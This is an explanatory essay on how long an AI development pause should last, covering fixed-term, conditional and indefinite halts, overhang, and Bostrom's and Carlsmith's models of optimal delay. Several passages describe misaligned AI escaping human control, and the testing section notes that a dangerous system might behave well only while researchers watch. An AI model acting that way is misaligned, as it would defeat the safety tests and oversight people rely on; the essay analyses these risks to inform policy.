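# How Long Should an AI Pause Last? Fixed Terms, Indefinite Moratoria and the Risk of an Uncontrolled End

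## What a pause on AI is and how it can end

A pause on AI is a deliberate halt to some part of AI development, usually the training of systems more capable than any that exist. Its advocates mostly fear a catastrophe in which a future system acts on goals that its makers never intended and nobody can stop it. They want time to learn how to build such systems safely and to set up institutions that can oversee the companies building them. They disagree about how long that will take. Proposals since 2023 have ranged from six months to several decades, and some have no end date.

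Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, disclosed that his company had put off a training run, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 30 November 2026). *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, a Nautilus article from the same month, reports that the governments of the United States and China, where the leading developers work, have so far refused to slow AI by regulation.

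### What stops, and what the halt is for

Developers train a large AI model by running huge amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, using thousands of specialised chips, and changing the numbers until the output improves. The first stage, pretraining, gives the model its general knowledge. Later stages shape its behaviour and improve particular skills. *Frontier training* means the largest training runs, which developers expect to produce a model better than the current best.

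Many proposals for a pause set a limit on computing power, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) explains the reasoning behind the best-known proposal, which came from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. Most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for the power of the resulting model, so a pause could cover every run above some threshold. Other AI research would continue, and people could still use models already on the market. *Pause For Thought*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarizes a 2023 debate in which forecasters and activists worried about AI described much the same kind of pause. In their version, governments would enforce the threshold by monitoring high-performance chips and refusing to export them to countries that did not join.

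Pausing is distinct from *pacing*, which *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses to mean moderating when AIs above a given level of capability appear in a given jurisdiction. A developer can pace itself by going slowly, without ever stopping. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for pacing but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

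An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues goals other than the ones its developers meant to give it. The catastrophic risk from misaligned AI is the chance that such a system becomes able to outmanoeuvre people, escapes their control and does harm on the scale of a civilisation, up to human extinction. Amodei thinks this risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. *Pause For Thought* puts the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned the industry for some twenty years, expects that building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions would most likely kill everyone, as Business Insider reported in 2023. These are all personal judgements and are not based on measurement.

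### Four kinds of halt

A *fixed-term pause* has an end date from the start. The standard example is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023 that has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose one if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols for independent auditors to enforce.

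The words "at least" make six months a minimum, which makes the category slightly less clear. The institute also conceded in its FAQs that the governance work on its list would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped a short pause would build the political will for the rest.

Fixed terms can be much longer. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed stopping frontier training for perhaps ten years and building the restriction into the hardware. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher in the group, told Nautilus that factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and would instead make chips that can only run existing ones.

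A *conditional pause* starts, ends, or both, when stated conditions are met. The familiar version is a promise to stop when a danger sign appears. *Pause For Thought* calls this a surgical pause: the leading lab carries on until dangerous AI is close and only then stops, because safety researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones. OpenAI and an earlier incarnation of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had made similar promises, which the essay describes as having varying levels of believability. Amodei writes in his essay that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. This is a looser promise, and it leaves the judgement to the company.

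A lab that stops alone is *burning a lead*, which means slowing down for no longer than its rivals need to catch up. If the West were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the surgical pause would last just under two years. The plan therefore depends on knowing how near the danger is and how far behind the rivals are, but perhaps nobody will know either at the time.

A pause can also end on a condition that does not concern the safety of any model. David Manheim, a participant in the 2023 debate, suggested a monitoring agency modelled on the American drug regulator, and one form of his idea is a pause that lasts until the agency exists. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the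 talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race, development would resume, as slowly as possible without losing to China, with the safety problem still unsolved.

An *indefinite moratorium* has no end date, though it may have conditions for lifting it. A week after the open letter, Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, called for a moratorium on large training runs that would be "indefinite and worldwide", with no exception for governments or militaries. He had refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He argued that the field took more than sixty years to get from the first notion of AI to the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long, with no second attempt if the first one fails. He wanted to shut down the large chip clusters, track all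 sales of the chips, and cap the computing power anyone may use for training, lowering the cap as training methods grew more efficient. He was also willing to have states destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

The Future of Life Institute made a similar shift. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence with no fixed end date. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it.

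A *permanent ban* is a halt that nobody ever lifts, whether or not anyone intended that. No one can identify it on the day it starts, unlike the other three. Most participants in the 2023 debate thought that any pause would have to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would eventually make training feasible for anyone.

Real pauses can combine a term with a condition. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposts a passage of Amodei's essay in which Anthropic postpones pretraining "by at least six weeks", from November to January. That sounds like a term, but the company's stated reason was a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation of models, which is a condition.

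### Why the first months may count most

If a pause lowers risk, a longer pause should lower it further, but it is unclear by how much. A longer pause can have *diminishing returns*, meaning that each added month lowers the risk by less than the month before. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 20% without a pause, and that each year of safety work during a pause halves the remaining risk. After *t* years the risk is 20% × ½^t, which is 14.1% after six months, 10% after one year and 5% after two. The table shows how much the risk falls over several stretches of the pause, both in this case and if halving takes ten years.

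| Stretch of the pause | Fall if risk halves every year (percentage points) | Fall if risk halves every ten years (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| First six months | 5.9 | 0.7 |
| Second six months | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| Whole second year | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Whole fifth year | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Whole tenth year | 0.02 | 0.7 |

If the benefit of pausing halves every year, the first six months of a pause do almost three hundred times as much good as the whole tenth year. At the slower rate, the tenth year still does more than half as much good as the first. The comparison depends on the rate, and yearly halving is an assumption, chosen because it is easy to compute, that needs to be tested against evidence.

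The curve may not have this shape. If Yudkowsky is right that the problem needs thirty years, risk might stay flat for decades and then drop, and a six-month pause would barely reduce it. Lifland holds that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. How fast risk falls could also depend on when the pause comes. If safety researchers need advanced models to experiment on, a month of work with a nearly dangerous system may achieve as much as several months of work today.

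A pause also does harm, and that harm has no reason to shrink over time. Delaying a treatment by a year harms roughly as many patients in the tenth year of a pause as in the first. Other dangers also continue. *Pause For Thought* gives a world without AI a more than 50% chance of ending up dead or in steep decline within a century, mostly through engineered pathogens or slow social decay. Spread evenly, that is about half a percentage point a year. Compared with the figures in the table, this means the pause stops being worthwhile after its fifth year if the risk from AI halves yearly, and after its fifteenth if halving takes a decade. The even spread is crude, since *Pause For Thought* expects those dangers to need a few generations to become acute, so the early years should be less dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has built a fuller model of the same trade-off. Still, the crude estimate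 shows why two people who both accept diminishing returns can disagree by ten years about when to end a pause.

### Three ways to end

An *unpause* is the resumption of halted development. It happens because a set date arrives, because somebody decides that the conditions for resuming have been met, or because the halt breaks down.

A fixed end date is easy to check and requires no judgement, but it takes no account of how the safety work is going. The open letter's six months ran out on 22 September 2023, although the companies had kept building throughout. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI Development* (2023) cited hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, said there were still no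 new laws and no method for guaranteeing that a model behaves ethically. If the labs had stopped in March, they could have resumed that week with much the same gaps in law and safety, unless a real halt had made people work on them more urgently. The organisers of the 2023 debate could not find one participant to defend a plain six-month pause. Most people thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway.

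A pause that ends by decision lifts when conditions in the world meet a standard, so it needs both the standard and someone to judge whether it has been met. A developer might have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or training run is acceptably safe. *Greenlighting* is the procedure for giving a restricted developer permission to take the next step. In a *staged resumption*, the pause lifts in steps, each with its own limit and test. Nora Belrose opposed a pause in the 2023 debate. In a passage reprinted in *Pause For Thought*, she predicted that lifting the pause would become a politicised culture-war issue, almost totally disconnected from the state of safety research.

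A pause breaks down when a participant cheats, when an outsider catches up, or when training becomes cheap enough to hide. The result is an *uncontrolled unpause*, in which development resumes with no agreed limit on its speed. A pause that ends on a fixed date can have the same result if the end is abrupt and nobody has settled what comes next. Belrose thought that progress in countries outside the pause would set a deadline for those inside, and that political pressure to lift the pause quickly would make a gradual exit hard.

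The speed matters because of *overhang*, the unused capability that builds up while training is paused. Factories keep making better chips, researchers keep finding more efficient algorithms, and data keeps accumulating, so *effective compute* (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it) can grow throughout the pause. When the pause ends, developers can use all of it at once and skip the intermediate systems they would otherwise have built. Engineers use those weaker systems to find and fix mistakes while the mistakes are still survivable.

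Some plans try to stop the build-up. Yudkowsky's falling ceiling on training compute would offset better algorithms for as long as states enforced it. The ten-year hardware plan would cut off the supply of new training chips, but algorithms could still improve.

A disorderly end to a pause can therefore cancel the reduction in risk gained by making it longer. In the yearly-halving example, a twelve-month pause leaves a risk of 10% and a six-month pause leaves 14.1%, provided that neither restart adds risk. If the longer pause ends in a scramble that adds more than 4.1 percentage points, the shorter pause with an orderly exit was the better choice. Each additional year also reduces the risk by less. Extending a pause from four years to five lowers it by only 0.6 points, so even a slightly worse exit would cancel the benefit of the extra year.

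## Mathematical models of how long to wait

Extending a pause by a year is worthwhile only if the benefit exceeds what people lose by waiting. *Pause For Thought* counted that loss as the chance that something else destroys civilisation in the meantime. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts individual deaths instead. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could cure disease and reverse ageing. He compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, where a patient who waits for a better surgeon could die before the operation.

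### The basic formula

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are alive now, which philosophers call a *person-affecting* view. He assumes the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence, so he sets everyone's yearly chance of dying at 2.5%. If launching superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, about 1/1400 a year, and people can expect to live another 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. Launching now with a 97% risk of killing everyone is therefore about as good as never launching, since a 3% chance of 1,400 more years is worth 42 expected years, compared with 40 without superintelligence.

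Waiting improves the odds because safety research continues. Bostrom assumes that the risk of a failed launch falls smoothly from p₀ today to p₀e^(−rt) after *t* years. The rate *r* depends on *g*, the share of the remaining risk that research removes each year: r = −ln(1 − g). If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is 0.105. The life expectancy of people alive today, if the launch comes after *t* years, is then:

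E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ is the rate after it (1/1400). The first term is the life people get while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years. The best delay, t*, is the point where this curve peaks:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

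If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The table gives the results for an initial risk of 50%.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Both very slow and very fast progress shorten the wait. If research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, the first year lowers the risk from 50% to 49.5%. Meanwhile 2.5% of people die, half of whom an immediate launch would have saved, so the year's delay loses about 1.2 percentage points and gains 0.5. Later years gain even less. If research removes 90% each year, the risk falls from 50% to 5% in the first year and to 0.5% in the second, so further waiting soon gains little. From a starting risk of 50%, the longest wait is 9.6 years, which occurs when research removes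 about 7.5% of the remaining risk each year. Below about 2.3% a year, the formula gives no wait.

The formula also shows diminishing returns to waiting. At 10% yearly progress, an immediate launch yields a life expectancy of 700 years. Waiting one year adds 52 years, but the ninth year of waiting adds fewer than three. A five-year wait gives five-sixths of the benefit of the full 9.4-year wait, so stopping several years early loses little of it.

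Bostrom's model gives shorter waits than the five and fifteen years that follow from *Pause For Thought*. Starting from the same 20% risk, his formula gives a wait of 2.6 years if the risk halves every year and no wait if it halves every decade. The results differ because he puts the loss from a year's delay at 2.5%, compared with about half a percent on the essay's figures.

### How preferences change the answer

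Bostrom then adds three assumptions about what people might want. He discounts future years by 3% a year, so distant centuries count for less. He assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. He also lets each added year matter less to someone who already expects a very long life, which makes people more cautious about gambling. The table shows the effect of adding these assumptions one at a time, again starting from a 50% risk.

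| Assumptions | 1% progress | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Plus 3% discounting | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Plus doubled quality of life | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| Plus caution about gambles | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years | 1.6 years |

If safety research goes slowly, the best wait varies from zero to 29 years depending on how much someone cares about the distant future. That preference hardly matters if research goes quickly, so people with opposite views about discounting could agree on a pause of two to four years if they both expect fast progress.

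The best delay also depends on age. At 10% yearly progress, the basic formula gives a delay of about four months for someone with ten years left and nearly thirteen years for someone with sixty. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the best delay for society.

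The length of the wait also depends on how much people would gain from a successful launch. A LessWrong commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doubted that everyone would get the new medicine, since rich people or countries might keep it to themselves. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the average life, the basic formula would give a wait of 19.5 years instead of 9.4 in the 10% case.

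### Pausing after the system exists

Supporters of a surgical pause expect safety research to speed up once there is an advanced system to study. Bostrom builds this into his model by splitting the timeline into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have a system they could deploy that counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he does not define precisely. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before they launch it.

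Phase 2 has four parts, each with its own rate of progress. Suppose the risk stands at 50% when it begins.

- Phase 2a lasts 0.3 years, or 3.6 months, and risk falls at a rate of 70% a year. Researchers can run the real system in confinement, look for ways it fails, and use it to speed up their own work. The risk drops to 35%.
- Phase 2b lasts one year at 25%. The easiest problems are gone, but researchers still have the system to study and advanced tools to help them. The risk drops to 26%.
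- Phase 2c lasts five years at 5% in half of Bostrom's scenarios and 10% in the others. At 5%, the risk drops to 20%.
- Phase 2d goes on forever at 2% a year and consists of fundamental research.

Bostrom calls the early burst a "safety windfall". In this example, the first 1.3 years remove 24 percentage points of risk, and the next five remove only six.

He computes the best pause for eight scenarios that differ in how long AGI takes to arrive and how fast ordinary safety research reduces risk. The table shows the four scenarios in which ordinary research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. The percentages along the top are the risk of launching today, before any Phase 1 research.

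| Years until AGI | 5% risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
| 10 | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

The same few pause lengths recur because of the model's assumptions about when each phase ends. Phase 2a ends after 3.6 months, 2b after 1.3 years and 2c after 6.3 years. Across all eight scenarios and seven levels of risk, some pause is best in 44 cases, and in 32 of them the best pause ends exactly at one of those boundaries. The advice to pause for about a year therefore largely follows from Bostrom's guess that good progress lasts about a year.

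Bostrom has arguments for that guess but no measurements, because nobody has timed safety research on a finished AGI. He tells readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. The windfall also shortens the pause considerably. With all of Bostrom's preferences included and steady progress of 10% a year, the best wait starting from a 50% risk is 8.4 years. It falls to 4.1 years when the windfall is added and AGI is available now.

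Bostrom also lets the decision-maker speed up Phase 1. If AGI is ten years away and the initial risk is 50%, the best plan is to get AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, 8.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. The risk at launch is then 26%. Waiting the full ten years and then pausing for 1.3 would reduce it to about 16%, but in the model the deaths and the delay outweigh the extra safety. The case for speeding up weakens at the highest initial risks. With a 95% risk and AGI five years away, the best plan is not to speed up at all, and to pause for five years once AGI arrives.

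Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and slow down just before deployment. Most proposals for a pause would stop developers from training the dangerous system. Bostrom's pause starts after the system has been built, so it also depends on people keeping a superintelligence confined and secure for months or years. His model includes the risk of launching the system but not the risk that it escapes before launch.

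The best pause also depends on how the death rate changes during Phase 2. If the death rate doubled because near-AGI systems had made the world more dangerous, the best pause starting from a 20% risk, with AGI available now, would fall from 1.3 years to about half a year. If medicine instead cut the death rate to 1/1400 before the launch, the best pause starting from a 50% risk would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a lower discount rate. Some readers complained that Bostrom treats ordinary progress in life extension as a side case, and one brought up cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival. Bostrom replied that advances in either would lengthen the best wait, but that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and longevity research has been slow.

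### Letting test results decide

In Bostrom's testing model, unlike the models so far, the decision-maker does not know how dangerous the system is. When AGI arrives, the chance that launching it would end in catastrophe is one of seven values between 1% and 99%, all equally likely. Safety work then lowers the risk on the Phase 2 schedule. Each time it has removed another fifth of the risk, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

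Before the first test, each of the seven possibilities has a probability of about 14%. If the system passes, the probability that it is the safest kind rises to 24%, and the probability that it is the most dangerous kind falls to 5%. If it fails, these probabilities are 0.3% and 28%. After each result, the decision-maker updates the probabilities and chooses again whether to launch or keep waiting. Bostrom finds the best choice for every possible set of probabilities by working backwards from a distant end point.

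The best plan is then a rule for responding to evidence, with no set date. In the scenario where AGI is available now and ordinary progress is 5% a year, the average wait is 1.4 years if the system's initial risk is 1%, 4.9 years if it is 50% and 8.9 years if it is 99%. Such a rule is a conditional pause, and it does better than the best fixed-term pause in all eight scenarios.

Testing can lengthen or shorten the pause. In the scenario just described, the best fixed term is 3.9 years. Tests raise the average pause to just over five years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If ordinary progress is 10% a year instead, tests cut the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2. The risk at launch rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%, but fewer people die waiting, and the plan is better overall.

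The improvement is small in every scenario, between 0.06% and 3.6% of expected value. Bostrom attributes this partly to his assumption that tests are rare and not very sensitive. At 5% ordinary progress, the first three tests come within two years and the fourth only after about six. But the model also favors testing by assuming that a dangerous system cannot learn to pass. A real one might behave well only while researchers were watching, and passing would then be much weaker evidence that it was safe. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to stop when the results are bad.

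### Whether future generations count

Most of the criticism posted under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concerned the decision to count only people alive today. Jan Kulveit objected that even those people want things the model ignores, including happy lives for their children and for the world not to end. He also expected people to quote the paper as a general argument for going faster, despite its caveats.

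Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view is not his complete position. He thinks it could be one part of a more complicated ethics, so it is worth working out on its own. He expects concern for one's children, which favors a longer wait, to be roughly canceled by concern for one's parents, which favors a shorter one. He left the wish for humanity to survive to a separate analysis, which he has not yet written.

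The commenter habryka was harsher, comparing the view to that of a sociopath who will kill anyone to stay alive. He argued that an earlier generation following it would have gambled humanity's existence on any slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments in practice come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people, and that they often leave later generations with debt. Habryka accepted that people care less about the future than about the present, but denied that they are indifferent to human extinction as long as everyone now alive has a pleasant life. Another commenter sided with Bostrom, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the plainest way, did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad.

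Habryka is right on the point that matters for a pause. A person can care far more about living people than about future ones and still want to sacrifice something to avoid extinction. Another reader calculated how much difference this makes by taking Bostrom's basic formula and supposing that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a 20% initial risk and 10% yearly progress, the wait grew from eight months to eleven years, life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. Every delay in Bostrom's first table grew by at least four years. The method is crude, since it finds the longest wait people would accept and not the best one, but the short waits clearly depend on giving future people no weight. The same reader found a misprint in that table. For a 95% risk and 1% progress, the wait should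 be about 31.4 years, not 14.3.

The same reader objected to the 97% figure. Bostrom says in a footnote that his risk of catastrophe can also stand for the fraction of humanity that dies. If so, by the same arithmetic it would be worth killing 97% of people to give the other 3% a lifespan of 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that average life expectancy goes up, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models include some of the factors it leaves out. He also thinks that deliberately killing people may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead.

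### The price of a year's delay

Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, discusses Bostrom's model in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He calls leaving out future people a "morally glaring omission". He also doubts that the model describes what living people want, because if it did, they would already be organising their lives around surviving until a safe superintelligence arrives, and they are not.

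Carlsmith replaces the formula with a rough rule. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. He puts the chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation at about 10% a century, or 0.1% a year. Even if a safe superintelligence removed both dangers, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by at least roughly 0.1 percentage points, for someone who cares mainly about civilisation's long future, or 1 percentage point, for someone who cares mainly about people alive today. Carlsmith thinks research could easily achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades. He concludes that at least a few years of delay are likely to be worthwhile, and possibly quite a few more.

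Carlsmith's death rate is less than a third of Bostrom's 2.5%. He says that Bostrom's figure looks too high, but that he has not fully traced the difference. Most of it seems to come from ageing. Bostrom takes the average 40 years of remaining life and spreads the deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day also works out at roughly 0.75% of the population a year. Carlsmith's rate is better for a pause of a few years, but over several decades it becomes too low because the people alive today grow old.

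The next table shows how much this matters, again from an initial risk of 50%. The third column uses Bostrom's basic formula with 0.75%. The last column shows how long the risk keeps falling by at least 0.1 percentage points a year, the low end of Carlsmith's rule.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Bostrom's formula | Same formula, 0.75% yearly deaths | Carlsmith's rule at 0.1 points |
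|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 26 years | About 160 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 20 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 2.2 years | 3.1 years |

The short entries are fairly reliable, but the longest are not, because they assume that research keeps removing the same share of risk for decades. The pause lengths under a strict person-affecting view and a view centred on civilisation's future differ by less than five years if safety research halves the risk every year, but by more than a century if it removes only 1% a year. How long to pause therefore depends more on the speed of safety research than on ethics, unless that research is slow.

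Carlsmith's rule also limits how much proof of safety to demand before lifting a pause. He criticises advocates who would wait for something like a formal proof, or who favour a pause even when the risk is 1% or less, without asking how fast the risk is falling. If the risk is 1% and research cuts it by a tenth each year, another year of pause lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, which only just meets the lowest version of his standard. His biggest doubt about his conclusion is that the world might become more dangerous during the pause, for instance because existing AI makes biological weapons easier to build.

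### What happens when the wait is over

In the model from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the remaining wait shrinks by a year every year as long as research keeps its pace, because each year of progress lowers the starting risk for the next calculation. One reader suspected that the wait would never end, since people who got a three-year wait might get three years again if they reran the model a year later with the same life expectancy. Even with a shrinking wait, people may put off the decision, and Bostrom warns that a pause could become a permanent ban.

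His formula assumes that the pause holds perfectly and that development resumes at the level of risk the research has reached. Carlsmith's estimate likewise assumes an ideal world in which people can stop and restart AI development rationally and without side effects. Neither calculation includes the harm from an overhang or a scramble at the end. Bostrom lists these dangers outside his formula and says that his models do not by themselves support any policy. He is less worried about a front-runner using up its lead than about a halt by governments.

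His formula can be extended to include a bad exit. With a 50% initial risk and 10% yearly progress, the 9.4-year wait raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. A disorderly restart that added 19 percentage points to the risk would erase that gain. A five-year pause with a clean exit gives about 875 years, so the longer pause becomes the worse choice once its extra 4.4 years add about three percentage points to the risk at exit.

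## Expert judgements of what extra months and years would buy

Every model of the best pause length depends on how fast safety research lowers the risk, which nobody has measured. The alternative is to ask people who have thought about the problem for a long time. Some of them say how much time they would want, with answers from about a month to several decades. A few also explain why they think another year would be worth more or less than the one before.

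### From ten years to one month

The most detailed plan for a long delay is *AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040 (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction.

The team's members put the chance that a misaligned AI literally drives humanity extinct at between 10% and 30%, according to *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Qubit. Even if the ten-year delay eliminated this particular risk, it would reduce it by only one to three percentage points a year on average. That still meets Carlsmith's standard of 0.1 to 1 point a year, but with diminishing returns, the last few years could reduce the risk by much less than that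 average.

The plan also changes much more than the length of the pause. Developers make all their AI research public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and the rivals enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", a variation on nuclear deterrence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls a joint regulatory regime with China the linchpin, and says that America makes only good choices in the scenario. A world that could manage all this for ten years would have far more political will and competence than the present one, and would probably run a one-year pause better too. The plan therefore gives no clear estimate of what a tenth year alone would add.

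Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* reports that the plan pauses frontier development for a couple of years, so most of the ten-year delay must come from slower development under supervision.

A company acting alone has much less time, because it can pause only for as long as its lead over rivals lasts. The surgical pause in *Pause For Thought* lasted almost two years only because the rival in that example was two years behind. Supporters of surgical pauses advised very conservative estimates of both the length of the lead and when AI would become dangerous. In practice, the company would stop earlier than seems necessary and resume before its estimated lead runs out.

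Qubit reports that Kokotajlo has since polled an audience of about a hundred people by show of hands, roughly 40% of whom worked for leading AI companies. He asked how far ahead of its rivals a company would be once it had fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up to develop AI more safely. The typical answers were about three months and a third of the lead, which implies that the company would slow down by about one month.

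If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, one month lowers it to 18.9%, and using the whole three-month lead would lower it to 16.8%. A show of hands at a talk is weak evidence, although this audience knew the companies better than most. The calculation may underestimate the value of a month, since a company with fully automated research could do far more safety work in that time than people can today, but one month is still much shorter than two years.

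### Whether later years could be worth more

The philosopher William MacAskill and the computer scientist Wei Dai disagree about whether the value of extra time falls or rises as a pause gets longer. Dai thinks the world probably needs a pause of several decades to deal with some of the problems that advanced AI will cause. Beyond a takeover by misaligned AI, he worries that an AI that follows its instructions faithfully could still help a small group seize power, or gradually talk people into serious moral mistakes.

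MacAskill also wants to slow AI down, particularly around the point where it reaches human level. He focuses on the *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster. In his view, the benefit of stretching this period grows no faster than the logarithm of its length, so each doubling is worth at most as much as the one before. Adding six months to a six-month explosion would then be worth at least as much as adding ten years to a ten-year one. If the benefit is exactly logarithmic, a single month added to the six-month explosion is worth nearly 19 times as much as a month added to the ten-year one.

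He expects the real returns to fall even faster than that, because the easiest gains in research usually come early and extra time adds nothing once a problem is completely solved. Even a short delay would also reduce the chance that events take everyone by surprise.

MacAskill adds that nobody knows how hard these problems are, which gives a simple way to derive his logarithm. Suppose they take between six months and 32 years to solve, and the time needed is equally likely to fall within each doubling in that range. There are six doublings, so each adds about 17 percentage points to the chance of success, though the first takes six extra months and the last takes 16 extra years.

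Dai gives three reasons why returns might rise instead. One is that a good future may require people to solve several problems, with a failure on any of them losing most of the value. He illustrates this with the function

f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

where f(x) is the chance of having solved one problem after *x* units of time. The chance of failure starts at one half and halves every ten units. If there are four such problems, and success on one says nothing about success on the others, the chance of solving all four is f(x)⁴. The table adds a column for eight problems, which is an extension of his example.

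| Units of time | One problem solved | All four solved | All eight solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 75% | 32% | 10% |
| 20 | 87.5% | 59% | 34% |
| 30 | 93.8% | 77% | 60% |
| 40 | 96.9% | 88% | 78% |

With one problem, each stretch of ten units adds half as much as the stretch before. With four problems, the first ten units add 25 percentage points, the next ten add 27, and the following two stretches add 19 and 11. Solving one problem achieves little while the other three are likely to go wrong, and more as their prospects improve.

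Extra time is most valuable where the curve is steepest. If *u* is the chance that any one problem remains unsolved and there are *n* problems, the slope is proportional to n × u × (1 − u)^(n−1), which is largest when u = 1/n. For four problems, the peak comes when each has a 25% chance of remaining unsolved, which happens at x = 10. For eight problems, it comes at x = 20.

Dai's example works with any unit of time. If the unit is a year, a six-month pause adds 1.7 percentage points to the chance of success when there is one problem, 0.9 points when there are four and about 0.1 when there are eight. With four problems, the first six months add about 60% as much as the best six months anywhere on the curve, but with eight they add less than a tenth as much. So the argument is a strong one against very short pauses only if there are many separate problems, or if the odds of solving each are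 worse than even.

It also gives little reason to hold out for a long pause when only a short one is available. With four problems, a two-year pause adds 3.9 points, a little over four times as much as a six-month pause, so over periods this short the benefit of a pause is roughly proportional to its length.

Whether the returns to extra time rise at first depends on how good the odds of success already are. On curves like Dai's, returns always peak while the overall chance of success is below 37%, however many problems there are. Anyone who puts the chance of success without a pause above 37% should therefore expect diminishing returns from the first day. The AI Futures Project's members give humanity a 70–90% chance of avoiding extinction, so they would be in this group if extinction were the only kind of failure.

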